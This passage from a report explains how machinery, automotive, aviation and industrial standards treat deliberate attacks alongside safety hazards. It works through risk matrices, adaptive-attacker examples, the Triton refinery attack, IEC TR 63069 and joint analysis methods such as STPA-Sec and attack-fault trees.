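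Such rankings can be useful, but treating them as measurements is misleading. Braband examined a 2015 draft of an IEC 62443 part that failed its vote. The draft scored likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied them, with 4 as the tolerable result. To get the required security level, engineers divided the product by 4, subtracted a quarter and rounded down, up to a maximum of level 4. A likely attack with a minor impact scored 4 × 2 = 8 and needed level 1, while a possible attack with a moderate impact scored 3 × 3 = 9 and needed level 2. But multiplying the scores has no clear meaning, because they only put the categories in order, and a score of 4 does not mean twice as likely as a score of 2.

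*Railway Safety and Security*, a paper from around 2009 by Schnieder, Schnieder and Ständer, makes a different case for treating safety and security alike. It represents the vocabulary of Guide 51 and of a draft security guide as Petri nets, which are diagrams of conditions and the events that lead from one to the next. The two chains of causes have the same structure and differ mainly in their trigger. Safety harm starts inside the system, while security harm usually comes from outside or, if it starts inside, from intentional misuse. This is a good argument for using the same steps in both fields, from finding dangers to reducing them. It does not help engineers estimate probabilities, because they may be able to measure the frequency of only one trigger.

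Safety analysts also estimate human error, so the involvement of people does not by itself rule out estimating a probability. Many operators perform similar tasks, so analysts can observe how often they make mistakes. An operator who misreads a gauge does so by accident, and will not look for a new way to make the mistake after the designer replaces the gauge. The worker who ties back the robot's gate switch is harder to model, because that person may find a way round a better switch. A designer can remove that worker's motive, but not the motive of a saboteur, who wants to cause the harm itself.

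Ladkin's argument also applies better to one factory than to a mass-market product. Nobody can predict a single quarrel, but across millions of kitchen knives, the rate of deliberate injuries might be about as steady as the rate of accidental ones. Braband's point about randomness likewise concerns targeted attacks, and malware that spreads indiscriminately may be easier to treat statistically.

### Attackers who adapt

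Unlike a relay or a reactor, an attacker can respond to the risk assessment itself. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. A terrorist who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail. The middle attack then becomes the most likely, which makes the ranking wrong. Another terrorist might choose whichever attack the experts think most likely to succeed, which would make even a random ranking correct.

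Keeping the assessment secret does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. Suppose attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 for one type of attack, or to 200,000 for both. A defender who relies on a conventional analysis would expect attack B and put all the defences there. But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether B will work, and switch to A if it won't. The attacker may also be able to research both.

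The table applies the figures from Brown and Cox to each case.

| What the attacker can find out first | Expected deaths if all defences go to B | Expected deaths if the defender splits them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Concentrating on B is best only if the attacker learns nothing. A defender who does not know what the attacker can learn may prefer to split the defences, because this limits expected deaths to 144,000 in the worst case. Brown and Cox recommend this kind of robust decision, which does not require a single estimate of the probability of each attack.

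Data on past attacks can also mislead a defender. In another invented example from Brown and Cox, skilled attackers have mostly chosen type A attacks and unskilled attackers type B. Skilled attackers succeed in 50% of A attacks and 91% of B attacks, while unskilled attackers succeed in 5% and 10%. Overall, 46% of past A attacks have succeeded but only 11% of B attacks. A defender who knows only these overall rates would naturally want to strengthen the defences against A, but pushing either group from A to B would roughly double its success rate.

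Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, criticised the standard formula as a guide to spending. Cox favoured models in which defenders predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*. These models need assumptions about what the attacker wants and knows, so uncertainty about people remains. However, they let a defender check whether a new safeguard would only move the attack elsewhere.

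### Why malice still belongs in the assessment

The difficulty of estimating attacks, like ISO's practical reasons for a separate assessment, justifies using a different method but not leaving attacks out. A designer who adds up the risks to people near a robot but omits attacks has in effect given attacks a probability of zero, which is harder to defend than a rough ranking.

Much of a safety assessment also works without knowing how likely an attack is. The robot's arm hits just as hard no matter who raised its speed, so the safety team's estimate of severity remains valid. Safety engineers could treat attacks much like software faults. Braband points out that attacks and the design flaws that make them possible both have systematic causes. IEC 61508 already requires better development methods where probabilities are of little use, and a committee could take the same approach to vulnerabilities.

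Ladkin argues against using probability but still wants standards to cover more cybersecurity. In the 2022 post on the draft third edition of IEC 61508, Ladkin complained that cybersecurity had been "essentially completely left out", and reported having reduced an earlier role in maintaining the standard because of how the committee handled the issue. Ladkin blames engineers' limited familiarity with cybersecurity and large companies' manoeuvring to limit their responsibility and liability, rather than the mathematics.

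## What do security standards take on, and what do they leave out?

IEC 61508 refers engineers who identify a possible attack to IEC 62443, the industrial security series. A safety assessment identifies what could injure people, whereas a security assessment starts with an asset, such as a controller or its data, and identifies how somebody could compromise it. An injury counts in the security assessment if it results from the compromise.

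This method is suited to guarding against the intruder who raises the robot's speed limits. It is less suited to guarding against an authorized operator who injures a colleague with the robot, and it does almost nothing about an owner who does the same.

### What IEC 62443 protects

The series is based on terms and concepts from IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2009). This is a technical specification, a type of document for subjects that are still developing or that lack the support needed for a full standard. IEC's catalogue still lists the 2009 edition.

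IEC uses "security" to mean preventing illegal or unwanted penetration of an industrial control system, inappropriate access to confidential information in it, and "intentional or unintentional interference with the proper and intended operation" of the system. A technician who connects an infected laptop by mistake therefore causes a security problem without hostile intent.

IEC defines an asset as a physical or logical object that an organisation owns or looks after and that has value to it. Under this definition, the interlock that protects a technician standing beside the robot is an asset, but the technician is not. IEC lists ten reasons why a system might need protection. Some are commercial, such as economic value or intellectual property. Others concern people, such as when an asset is necessary to protect staff, contractors and visitors, or to protect the public "from events caused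 by a manufacturing or operating process".

The same scope clause includes injury as a possible result of a compromise. The series covers systems "whose compromise could result in the endangerment of public or employees health or safety", or could damage public confidence, reveal secrets, pollute the environment or cost money. IEC defines compromise as the "unauthorized disclosure, modification, substitution, or use of information". If the intruder changes the robot's speed limit and the technician is injured as a result, the compromise is the changed setting, and the injury is a consequence of it.

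IEC (2024), the newest edition of the ISA/IEC 62443 part for owners, lists health, safety and the environment among the primary objectives in industrial systems, along with limiting disruption to the business. Factory operators may care more about keeping a control system available than about keeping its data secret, while most office IT has the opposite priority. Eric Cosman, who co-chairs the committee behind the series, warned in Gas Processing News' *Update to ISA/IEC 62443 Standards addresses organization-wide cybersecurity* that a failure can have an "unrecoverable consequence" rather than a temporary financial loss.

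Security standards do not cover safety as rigorously as safety standards do, according to *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems*, by Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues. The IEC 62443 series can help a factory keep an intruder out of a robot's controller, but engineers still need the safety standards to work out how hard the robot's arm can hit and how quickly it must stop.

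### Who has to provide the protection

Cisco's *IoT Security Lab* describes three basic roles in the series. The product supplier makes the robot's controller, the system integrator connects it to the other machines, and the asset owner runs the factory.

IEC holds the asset owner, a role that includes the system's operator, "ultimately accountable" for secure operation. ISAGCA's *Security Lifecycles in the ISA/IEC 62443 Series*, a paper from an industry alliance that promotes the standards, describes security as a responsibility the owner shares with others until the system is dismantled. The owner carries out the first risk assessment and decides how much protection each part needs. At the end of the system's life, a maintenance company erases the sensitive data and takes the equipment out of service, with the owner's approval.

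The owner has a larger role here than in machinery safety, partly because control systems can last more than twenty years, often longer than anyone supports their software. Once support ends, the owner can no longer get security patches. IEC allows compensating measures in these cases, such as a locked cabinet around a controller with weak access control, or guards outside a control room.

This arrangement also makes the owner responsible for defending the system, because IEC gives the owner the job of deciding who may enter it and what they may do there.

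### Zones, conduits and seven requirements

The International Society of Automation (ISA), an American professional society, develops the series jointly with IEC. ISA's *Security for industrial automation and control systems, Part 3-2* (2020) sets out how to assess a system's security.

The team first draws a boundary around the system and makes an initial assessment. It then divides the system into zones, which are groups of assets with similar risks, and conduits, which are the communication links between zones. The robot's controller might be in one zone and the office computers in another, with a firewall on the conduit between them. The standard also covers separating safety-related equipment, wireless devices and temporarily connected devices, such as a technician's laptop.

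If the initial risk is higher than the owner can tolerate, the team assesses each zone and conduit in detail. It identifies threats and vulnerabilities, estimates the consequences and likelihood of an attack, and chooses countermeasures. It then repeats the estimate to find the remaining risk. The owner has to approve the result.

Cusimano chaired the task group that wrote this part, and Braband contributed to it. They disagreed about how far anyone can estimate the likelihood of an attack, but the published standard still calls for an estimate. An annex gives several example matrices for combining likelihood with consequence, but the user chooses which matrix to use.

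Each zone and conduit also receives a target security level. The backup software company Bacula Systems summarises the levels as a scale of threats, from casual errors to sophisticated attacks. After installation, the owner checks that the protection achieved meets or exceeds the target, according to Microchip's *The ISA/IEC 62443 Approach to Security*.

IEC (2013) grouped the technical measures under seven "foundational requirements". The table applies them to the robot, using explanations from PLCnext's *Foundational Requirements (FR) and System Requirements (SR)* and Control Global's *IEC 62443 and zero trust* (2025).

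| Foundational requirement | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | Check who a user is before allowing access | An engineer has to log in to see the robot's settings |
| Use control | Limit what an authorised user can do | An operator can start the robot but cannot raise its speed limit |
| System integrity | Prevent unauthorised changes | The controller rejects a program that somebody has altered |
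| Data confidentiality | Prevent unauthorised disclosure | The factory encrypts the robot's programs |
| Restricted data flow | Limit communication between zones | Office computers can read the robot's settings but not change them |
| Timely response to events | Detect and respond to incidents | A change to the speed limit alerts the security staff |
| Resource availability | Keep the system working and restore it after an attack | A flood of network traffic does not stop the controller |

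Most of these measures keep out people without permission, or limit the damage if they get in. Use control applies most directly to people who already have permission.

### A threat analysis for a car

ISO/SAE 21434 gives carmakers a procedure called threat analysis and risk assessment. Its definitions appear in online notes by Vicky and in TTVMA's *道路車輛網路安全工程產業指引* (2026), a Taiwanese industry guide to vehicle cybersecurity.

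Suppose a car has automatic emergency braking. A radar detects an obstacle, and a controller sends a command to the brakes. With invented ratings, the analysis might go as follows:

1. Identify the assets. An asset has cybersecurity properties, and losing one of them can lead to damage. Here the asset is the braking command, and the property is integrity, since the brakes should act only on genuine commands.
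2. Describe the damage scenario, which is a harmful outcome that involves the vehicle and affects a road user. The car brakes hard on a motorway for no reason, and the car behind runs into it.
3. Describe the threat scenario, in which the compromise of an asset leads to that damage. Somebody sends the brakes a forged command.
4. Find the attack paths. The attacker could break into the car's internet-connected entertainment system and reach the brakes from there, or could plug a device into the diagnostic socket under the dashboard.
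5. Rate the feasibility of each path as high, medium, low or very low. The remote path needs months of expert work, so the team rates it low. The socket needs only ordinary equipment but requires access to the car, so the team rates it medium.
6. Rate the impact as severe, major, moderate or negligible in each category of damage. A motorway collision can kill, so the safety impact is severe. The effect on privacy is negligible.
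7. Determine the risk value. Suppose the manufacturer uses a scale from 1 to 5, on which a severe impact scores 4 with medium feasibility, 3 with low and 2 with very low. The socket then scores 4 and the remote path 3.
8. Choose a treatment. The manufacturer can avoid the risk, reduce it, share it or accept it. It decides to add a cryptographic code that proves each command is genuine. If this makes both paths very low in feasibility, both scores fall to 2.

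Remote attacks are realistic. Hänninen and colleagues mention a demonstration in which people took control of a Jeep Cherokee's brakes and steering through its entertainment system.

According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), the team has to derive the safety rating from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, rather than make up its own scale for injuries. Safety and security standards therefore rate the severity of a collision the same way, even though they cover different causes.

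Security standards differ from safety standards in how they treat likelihood. UL Solutions' *Threat Analyses and Risk Assessment in Practice* bases the feasibility rating on five factors: the time, expertise, product knowledge and equipment an attack requires, and the window of opportunity. None of them concerns whether anybody wants to attack, so carmakers can avoid the estimate of motive that Ladkin considered impossible. But an easy attack that nobody has a reason to carry out gets the same feasibility rating as an equally easy one that criminals would pay for.

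UL Solutions describes the final step as multiplying impact by feasibility, but a matrix doesn't require multiplication, so it avoids the problem that Braband found in the draft for industrial systems. Somebody still has to choose the values in the matrix, and itemis points out that in the standard's own example, a negligible impact gives the same risk value however easy the attack is.

The invented example also shows a weakness, because the remote path scored lower than the socket path even though a remote attacker might be able to stop thousands of cars at once, while an attacker who uses the socket has to get into each car. A manufacturer could correct for this by adding an impact category for the number of vehicles, since the standard allows extra categories with a suitable justification.

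### Limits in the scope clauses

An advisory committee on information security and data privacy wrote Guide 120, IEC's security counterpart to Guide 51. The 2023 edition replaced the first edition from 2018. It defines terms and gives guidance on handling vulnerabilities, securing the supply chain and keeping a system safe during an attack. IEC kept the definition of risk that Ladkin had criticised in a 2017 draft, but now acknowledges in a note that statistics often cannot supply the probability of a security risk.

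The guide covers cybersecurity but excludes "non-electrotechnical aspects of security such as societal security", unless they directly interact with electrotechnical security. "Societal security" is a broad term for protecting society from disasters and disruption, including those that people cause on purpose. A committee that follows the guide has a clear reason to consider somebody who hacks an electric drill, but not somebody who uses an unaltered drill to break into a house.

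Aviation security standards are narrower in scope. The American standards body RTCA publishes the airworthiness security process as DO-326A, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published the same process as ED-202A. EUROCAE has since replaced ED-202A with ED-202B, *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024). The new version still covers only one kind of threat to aircraft safety, which the industry calls intentional unauthorised electronic interaction.

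GlobalSpec, an engineering reference site, reproduces the definition from the American version. It covers human actions that could affect an aircraft through unauthorised access to electronic information or system interfaces, or their unauthorised use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. The definition includes malware on an infected device but "does not include physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming", so it doesn't cover a saboteur who cuts a flight computer's cable instead of altering its software.

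This separate process exists partly because aviation safety guidance left out deliberate acts. The *DO-326B / ED-202B Intro to Aviation Cyber-Security White Paper* from AFuzion, a company that trains aviation engineers, explains that American and European regulators defined the "events" in a safety analysis in a way that excluded deliberate human interference. The result resembles ISO's division of machinery safety, in that the safety analysis leaves out attackers and the security analysis covers only some of what is missing.

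### How the standards treat an authorised insider

ISO defines an attack on a machine as an attempt to gain unauthorised access. This would leave out insiders who already have access, such as an operator who logs in normally and swings the robot's arm at a colleague. IEC 62443 covers more than this definition does.

IEC defines an attack as a deliberate attempt to "evade security services and violate the security policy of a system". A note describes an "inside attack", in which someone with authorised access to a system's resources "uses them in a way not approved by those who granted the authorization". The factory gave the operator access to the robot to move metal parts, not to hit people, so using it to hit someone is an attack under the note.

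The main definition fits less well, because the operator's password works, the command is valid and the operator doesn't need to evade anything. But IEC wrote the note specifically about insiders, and the note would have little purpose if a valid login excluded them.

An insider can also become an outsider. Hänninen and colleagues describe a disgruntled former employee who hacked into a water treatment facility in Queensland, Australia, and released nearly a million litres of raw sewage into waterways and parks. In IEC's terms this was an outside attack, because the attacker no longer had permission to use the system. ISA's definition of an outsider, which IADC's *Risk Mitigation Controls* reproduces in a glossary for the drilling industry, explicitly covers former insiders. One practical defence, included in IEC's 2024 requirements for owners, is to remove a person's account when they leave.

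The main defence against misuse by people who still work there is use control. MITRE's *Authorization Enforcement* (2020) recommends giving each privilege only to users who need it under approved security policies. Privileges can restrict functions such as acknowledging alarms, changing setpoints and modifying control algorithms, according to the same IADC glossary. IEC also requires owners to separate duties and to require more than one approval. At the highest security level, components must be able to require two people to approve an action that could seriously affect the industrial process. The details may change, since a draft European amendment, ELOT's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), would modify the component standard's clause on use control.

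These measures work without anyone knowing what the user intends. If no operator can raise the speed limit alone, a malicious operator cannot either. But every operator must be able to move the arm, and removing that privilege through use control would make the robot useless. The fence and the interlock on the gate would protect the colleague better than any password.

ISO/SAE 21434 treats insiders differently. An attacker is anyone who carries out an attack path, which the standard defines as a "set of deliberate actions to realize a threat scenario". The definition doesn't mention permission, so an attacker can be the car's owner or a mechanic using the manufacturer's own diagnostic tool.

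However, a threat scenario requires the compromise of an asset. Suppose a driver brakes hard on a motorway to make the car behind crash. The act is deliberate and the collision is as severe as in the earlier analysis, but the brakes correctly carried out a genuine command. No asset was compromised, so the team has no threat scenario or attack path to rate. A driver who uses the car as a weapon is excluded at the same step.

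IEC Guide 120 is less clear. Its definition of an attack includes an attempt to "make unauthorized use of an asset", which might cover the robot's operator. But the guide defines authorisation as permission to access a resource, and does not state whether permission for one purpose extends to another.

The aviation definition raises the same difficulty. It covers a mechanic who has a valid login but loads altered software, because the modification is unauthorised. A pilot who deliberately crashes an aircraft with the ordinary controls is harder to place. An airline could call this an unauthorised use of the electronic interfaces, but those interfaces exist to carry out the pilot's commands. Malice alone does not settle the question, since ASTM (2023), a standard practice for protecting aircraft systems, defines the actors behind a threat as "individuals, groups, or states with malicious intent"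 but covers only risks from unauthorised electronic interaction.

### When the harm happens somewhere else

The operator and the pilot cause harm at or near the equipment. Suppose instead that an employee in a machine shop stays late and uses a milling machine to make gun parts. The employee has a login and permission to run the machine, and the machine works properly. Nobody in the building gets hurt, but someone is shot with the gun months later in another city.

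IEC's note on inside attacks can still cover this, because the employer did not approve of the work. Use control could also help prevent it if the shop allowed operators to run only approved programs, required a second person to approve new ones, and kept a log of every job. However, use control only enforces the shop's policy, so it would not block the work if that policy let any operator run any program.

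If the owner makes the gun parts, the note no longer applies, because the owner grants the authorisation and needs no one else's approval. The owner also accepts the risk assessment and is accountable for the security programme, so there is no defender to act against the owner. The scope clause does little to help. It includes assets that protect the public from "events caused by a manufacturing or operating process", but a later shooting is not such an event in any ordinary sense. A robot's owner who injures someone with an unaltered robot also falls outside the definition of an inside attack, because that owner grants the authorisation too.

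The answer can change with the business model. Suppose a company keeps the milling machine and rents out time on it over the internet, on terms that forbid making weapons. The company now decides which uses are authorised. If a customer makes gun parts, that unapproved use fits IEC's description of an inside attack, although the parts and the eventual victim are the same as before. A company that sells the machine outright gives up that control. Even the rental case fits the description only because the company chose to forbid weapons, which IEC's definition does not require.

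## How are safety and security engineered together?

In 2017 intruders used malware called Triton to attack the safety system of an oil refinery in Saudi Arabia. They gained remote access to an engineering workstation, a computer that staff use to program safety controllers, according to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*. They then tried to reprogram the controllers, which are designed to shut the plant down before a dangerous fault causes an accident. According to an FBI notice, Triton changed the controllers' firmware in memory to make safety systems fail or operate unsafely.

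The refinery's safety system, Schneider Electric's Triconex, runs in triplicate and checks its own integrity. StJohn-Green and Wetherill (2019), in *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe*, explain that this check revealed the intruders. The attack set off two emergency shutdowns, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*. Engineers normally value the check for reliability, but here it exposed an attack because the intruders made a mistake. More careful intruders might have got past it.

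US prosecutors later charged a programmer at an institute affiliated with Russia's defence ministry (Fortune, 2022). The Justice Department said Triton gave the conspirators the ability to damage the refinery and injure anyone nearby, according to TechTarget's *US indicts Russian nationals for critical infrastructure attacks*.

Triton shows what can go wrong when safety and security teams work apart. A conventional safety analysis assumes that failures are independent, that the system stays much as its designers left it, and that its users are honest. StJohn-Green and Wetherill imagine a disgruntled employee who wants to make a storage tank overflow. The employee has to defeat both the control system that fills the tank and the safety system that stops the filling, which would be fairly easy for someone who understands the instruments and can reach them.

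A security team may treat the engineering workstation as just another office computer unless a safety engineer explains what the workstation can reprogram.

### IEC's framework for cooperation

IEC published its main guidance on engineering safety and security together, IEC TR 63069, in May 2019. It explains how to apply the functional safety standard IEC 61508 and the industrial security standard IEC 62443 to the same system. As a technical report, it contains recommendations but no requirements.

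The committee first asked whether to manage safety and security "in cooperation, integrated, or separate". IEC settled on cooperation between two "domains". The safety domain consists of work done under IEC 61508 and the results of that work, and the security domain is the equivalent for IEC 62443. The two domains have separate definitions of risk. In the safety domain, risk is the combination of probability and severity, while in the security domain it is an expected loss, which depends on how likely a given threat is to exploit a given vulnerability and on the consequences if it does.

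Keeping both vocabularies makes misunderstandings likely, and the report offers limited help in avoiding them. In *IEC 63069, and Cybersecurity in IEC 61508*, Ladkin (2019) counted about 60 terms with more than one definition across the two series. For about half of these terms, the definitions differ moderately to significantly. IEC's table of such terms lists 12, and six of those have only one definition.

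Safety and security engineering are connected through what the IEC calls the security environment, an "area of consideration where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". Ladkin (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, quotes a fuller description from the report, in which the environment consists of all the countermeasures that protect the safety functions while they operate. These countermeasures apply at the perimeter, to interactions between the units inside it, and within each unit. For the factory robot, they could be a firewall, a rule that office computers can read the robot's settings but not change them, and a password on the safety controller.

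Three guiding principles describe how safety and security should relate to each other. Hunter (2019), a member of the working group behind the report, gives their titles and a personal interpretation of them in *Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures*.

1. **Protection of safety implementations.** Security countermeasures should protect safety functions from threats. Engineers who evaluate a safety function should assume that those countermeasures are effective.
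2. **Protection of security implementations.** Safety functions should not open a way round the countermeasures. An intruder might use an emergency password, for example, or exploit a flaw that engineers left unpatched to keep a safety system stable.
3. **Compatibility of implementations.** Countermeasures should not impair safety functions. Security software might mistake a genuine safety signal for an attack and block it, and a security test on a live system might set off an interlock.

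### Can safety engineers assume that security works?

The assumption in the first principle has drawn the most criticism. Ladkin does not object to recommending effective countermeasures, but thinks it wrong to evaluate safety as if they were already in place. Under the IEC's procedure, somebody analyses the threats and chooses countermeasures, and the safety engineers then do their own analysis assuming that security is assured. Ladkin found no provision in the report for checking whether the threat analysis was complete.

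Thomas (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, objected that the definition describes an environment everybody would like to have but doesn't help anyone build one or prove that they have it. Thomas (2020), in *A Comment on IEC TR 63069*, called the report "a misleading guide".

There is a reasonable case for the assumption. In the same mailing-list discussion, David Mentré gave the example of a networked railway interlocking, the system that stops signals and points from sending two trains onto the same track. An attacker who can overwrite its software can make it do anything, including cause a collision. Mentré asked how anyone could design a safe one without assuming that something keeps such attackers out.

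Hunter agreed, and added that nobody can be as certain that countermeasures work as they can be about a safety function. When engineers cannot establish how likely a component is to fail, the cautious practice is to assume that it will. Applying that practice to cybersecurity would mean giving the interlocking's software no credit for preventing collisions, however well its designers had built it. But Hunter accepted that IEC could have phrased the principle better. On Hunter's reading, security specialists have to satisfy their safety colleagues that they have minimised the risk before the safety work can go ahead.

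Hunter's reading is sensible, but the principle's wording does not require it. A safety engineer can follow the wording by writing only "security assumed". The definition of a security environment from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, makes this harder. Ladkin points out that an ETSI security environment has to list the threats and attackers it covers, so a safety engineer can at least see which ones are missing.

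Suppliers already rely on such assumptions. A functional safety specification from the OPC Foundation, an industry group for communication standards, describes no measures against malicious attacks and leaves security out of its compliance tests, but it requires a threat and risk analysis under IEC 62443 for the finished application. This can work well if the company that assembles the application does the analysis, but attacks will go unaddressed if that company assumes the supplier has already dealt with them.

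In 2019, Ladkin proposed that IEC 61508 itself require engineers to analyse threats and vulnerabilities, write cybersecurity requirements that address what they find, and meet those requirements. A rival proposal would have excluded cybersecurity analysis from the standard.

### Exchanges and trade-offs

IEC recommends safety and security activities for each stage of a system's life and shows how the two should interact. Hunter explains that the working group thought it impractical to merge safety and security risk management completely. The teams therefore work in parallel and exchange results.

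IEC also places both risk assessments inside a single higher-level assessment, and includes trade-off analysis among its topics. Suppose the supplier of the robot's controller releases a security patch. The security team wants to install it today because the flaw is public, but the safety team wants two weeks to check that the patched controller still stops the arm in time. Each team is right about its own risk, so someone responsible for both should decide. One option is to disconnect the robot from the network for those two weeks, which removes most of the exposure without running the arm on untested software.

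Clause 7.4, "Malevolent and unauthorized actions", covers deliberate harm. IEC assigns reasonably foreseeable misuse to safety and the prevention of malevolent and unauthorised actions to security, in separate subclauses. The safety team deals with a worker who ties back the switch on the robot's gate to save time, and the security team with a saboteur who disables the same switch. A third subclause covers combining password protection measures, which both teams may need.

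### From guidance to requirements

IEC tried a more detailed approach in *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (IEC PAS 63325, 2020), which covered how to manage changes jointly, coordinate risk assessments and resolve conflicts. It was a publicly available specification, a type of document that needs only a simple majority of the committee and that IEC must convert or withdraw within four years. IEC withdrew this one in January 2025.

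IEC is combining it with the 2019 report into a successor, the technical specification IEC TS 63069, according to PERA's *Combined Cybersecurity and SIS/SIL Design*, a training module by the control engineer Ian Gibson. *Framework for safety and security*, the project entry from the German standards body DIN, gives a start date of 25 April 2025 and a scope that includes "requirements and recommendations". It is uncertain how much will be binding, since Gibson described the contents of an undated committee draft as purely informative. The 2019 report is still in use, and a review of its European edition ended in February 2026 with a decision to confirm it.

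Gibson's module sets out a joint procedure based on an annex to the draft:

1. Define the project and identify the system.
2. Analyse the safety hazards and decide which safety functions the system needs.
3. Assign each safety function to a layer of protection.
4. Make an initial cybersecurity assessment, using the worst consequences from the hazard analysis.
5. Divide the system into zones and conduits, and write the initial safety requirements.
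6. If the initial risk is higher than the tolerable level, assess the cybersecurity risk in detail.
7. Combine the cybersecurity requirements with the safety requirements, and check the remaining risk. If it is still too high, go back. If no solution exists, reconsider the project itself.

Control, safety and cybersecurity engineers work with specialists in the process and its operation before the budget and timetable are final. The safety analysis still comes first, as in ISO/TR 22100-4, but PERA lets engineers return to it when the safety and security requirements conflict. The nuclear industry has had a similar debate. StJohn-Green and Wetherill warn that readers could take IEC 62859, a standard on coordinating safety and cybersecurity in nuclear plants, to mean that security comes in only after engineers have settled the safety design. Under guidance from the International Atomic Energy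 Agency, engineers instead consider safety and security together and repeatedly.

### Machinery and IEC TS 63074

IEC TS 63074, which replaced a 2019 report in 2023, is written for machine designers. It identifies the parts of IEC 62443 that matter for the control systems that keep a machine safe. It covers how each of the seven foundational requirements of IEC 62443 might affect these systems, as well as remote access, portable devices, wireless links and attacks through a direct physical connection. A clause added in 2023 deals with protection against corruption, which in EU machinery law means alterations to hardware, software or data that can make a machine dangerous.

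IEC states that the document focuses on "intentional malicious actions", but it excludes intentional manipulation of hardware, such as rewiring or swapping components, and foreseeable physical misuse, such as bypassing a guard switch. It therefore covers an intruder who disables the robot's interlock through the network, but not a saboteur who disables it with pliers. ISO/TR 22100-4 also leaves out people who physically defeat protective measures, so neither document helps a designer guard against this kind of sabotage.

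### When a password delays an emergency stop

According to PERA, the draft specification defines a conflict between safety and security as a situation in which a system cannot reach its required performance because safety measures and security countermeasures were not coordinated. Passwords are a common example. Hunter notes that an expired password or certificate could block access to a railway interlocking during an emergency.

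In a hypothetical example, a reactor starts to overheat, and the operator has 60 seconds after the alarm to shut off the supply of chemicals from a control screen. Noticing the alarm takes 10 seconds, working out the cause takes 25 and giving the command takes 5, which leaves 20 seconds. The security team then adds a login that takes 15 seconds. The operator can still finish in 55 seconds, but one typing error adds another 15 seconds, and the command comes too late.

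If operators under stress mistype their password one time in ten, the login makes the response fail in 10% of emergencies. That would use up the whole failure allowance of a safety function at SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, leaving none for equipment faults. The security team would probably miss this because the login works as intended, and the safety team might miss it too if it finished its analysis before anyone added the login.

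Removing the password would let anybody at the screen change the reactor's settings, which could be worse. A better solution would be to give the operator a hard-wired button that shuts off the supply without a login, since shutting it off makes the reactor safer. Restarting the reactor or changing its temperature limit would still require a login. An intruder in the control room could press the button and stop production, so the owner might lock the room. The IEC's withdrawn 2020 specification included physical measures to compensate for access control among its coordination measures.

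This solution depends on the reactor having a safe state that anyone may trigger. An aircraft in flight has no such state, so its engineers cannot let every passenger shut it down.

### Three methods of joint analysis

Researchers have developed many ways to analyse accidents and attacks together, including STPA-Sec, SAHARA and attack-fault trees, which take very different approaches. Two surveys, *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) and *Model-driven Engineering of Safety and Security Systems* (2020), cite work on cars, railways, ships and a pipeline.

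William Young and Nancy Leveson developed **STPA-Sec** from STPA, a method that treats accidents as failures of control. The analyst starts with the outcome to prevent. For the robot, that outcome is an injured worker, and the dangerous state is an arm that moves while somebody is inside the fence. The analyst draws a diagram showing who or what controls the arm and what information each controller receives. For every command, the analyst asks whether it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it too early or too late, or to continue it for too long or stop it too soon.

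In one dangerous case, the controller does not send a stop command when the gate opens. The analyst looks for every way this could happen, whether by accident or on purpose. The gate sensor might break, an engineer might enter the wrong setting, or an intruder might forge the sensor's signal. A switch that cuts the motor's power directly when the gate opens would protect against all three.

STPA-Sec needs no probabilities, so it avoids the difficulty of estimating how likely an attack is. However, it is weak on detail. StJohn-Green and Wetherill argue that top-down methods based on systems theory help engineers build better systems, but somebody still has to deal with particular vulnerabilities as they come to light.

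**SAHARA**, short for Security-Aware Hazard and Risk Analysis, adds attacks to the hazard analysis that carmakers already perform. The analyst considers six types of threat to each part of a car: impersonation, tampering, denying having taken an action, disclosing information, blocking a service and gaining extra privileges. The analyst then scores each threat for the resources and knowledge it requires and for how serious the result would be. Together the scores give a security level, which indicates how much protection the part needs.

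If a threat could endanger someone's life, the analyst also enters it in the ordinary safety analysis. Engineers then treat a forged brake command as a possible cause of sudden braking on a motorway and rate it like a malfunction. This is convenient because carmakers know the procedure, but one of the ratings depends on how often a car is in a dangerous situation, such as a tight mountain bend. That suits random faults, which seldom occur just there, but not attacks, because an attacker can wait for the bend.

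**Attack-fault trees** combine fault trees with attack trees. In a fault tree, the analyst writes an accident at the top and works down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An attack tree breaks an attack into steps in the same way. The *Safety-Security Co-Engineering Framework* (2022), from the European robotics project SESAME, gives both trees the same structure and treats a security violation as a type of failure, so an attack can appear anywhere in a tree that a fault can.

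The reactor described earlier overheats by accident once in ten years, and its shutdown system fails in one demand out of 2,000. Suppose there is also a 1 in 100 chance each year that an intruder gets into the plant's network and disables the shutdown system for the rest of the year. An intruder who gets in has a 1 in 5 chance of also making the reactor overheat. The intruder figures are invented.

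With faults alone, the yearly chance of uncontrolled overheating is 0.1 × 0.0005, or 0.00005. If the intruder has disabled the shutdown system, the reactor can overheat either by accident or on purpose, and the chance of at least one of these is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 0.28. Attacks therefore add 0.01 × 0.28, or 0.0028.

| Case | Yearly chance of uncontrolled overheating | Roughly once in |
|---|---|---|
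| Faults only | 0.00005 | 20,000 years |
| Faults and attacks | 0.00285 | 350 years |
| Faults and attacks, with the shutdown system off the network | 0.000051 | 19,600 years |

The last row assumes that the intruder can still get into the rest of the plant and make the reactor overheat, but can no longer reach the shutdown system. Disconnecting that system removes nearly all the extra risk. After the Triton attack, at least one supplier advised customers not to leave safety systems permanently connected to the control network, according to StJohn-Green and Wetherill.

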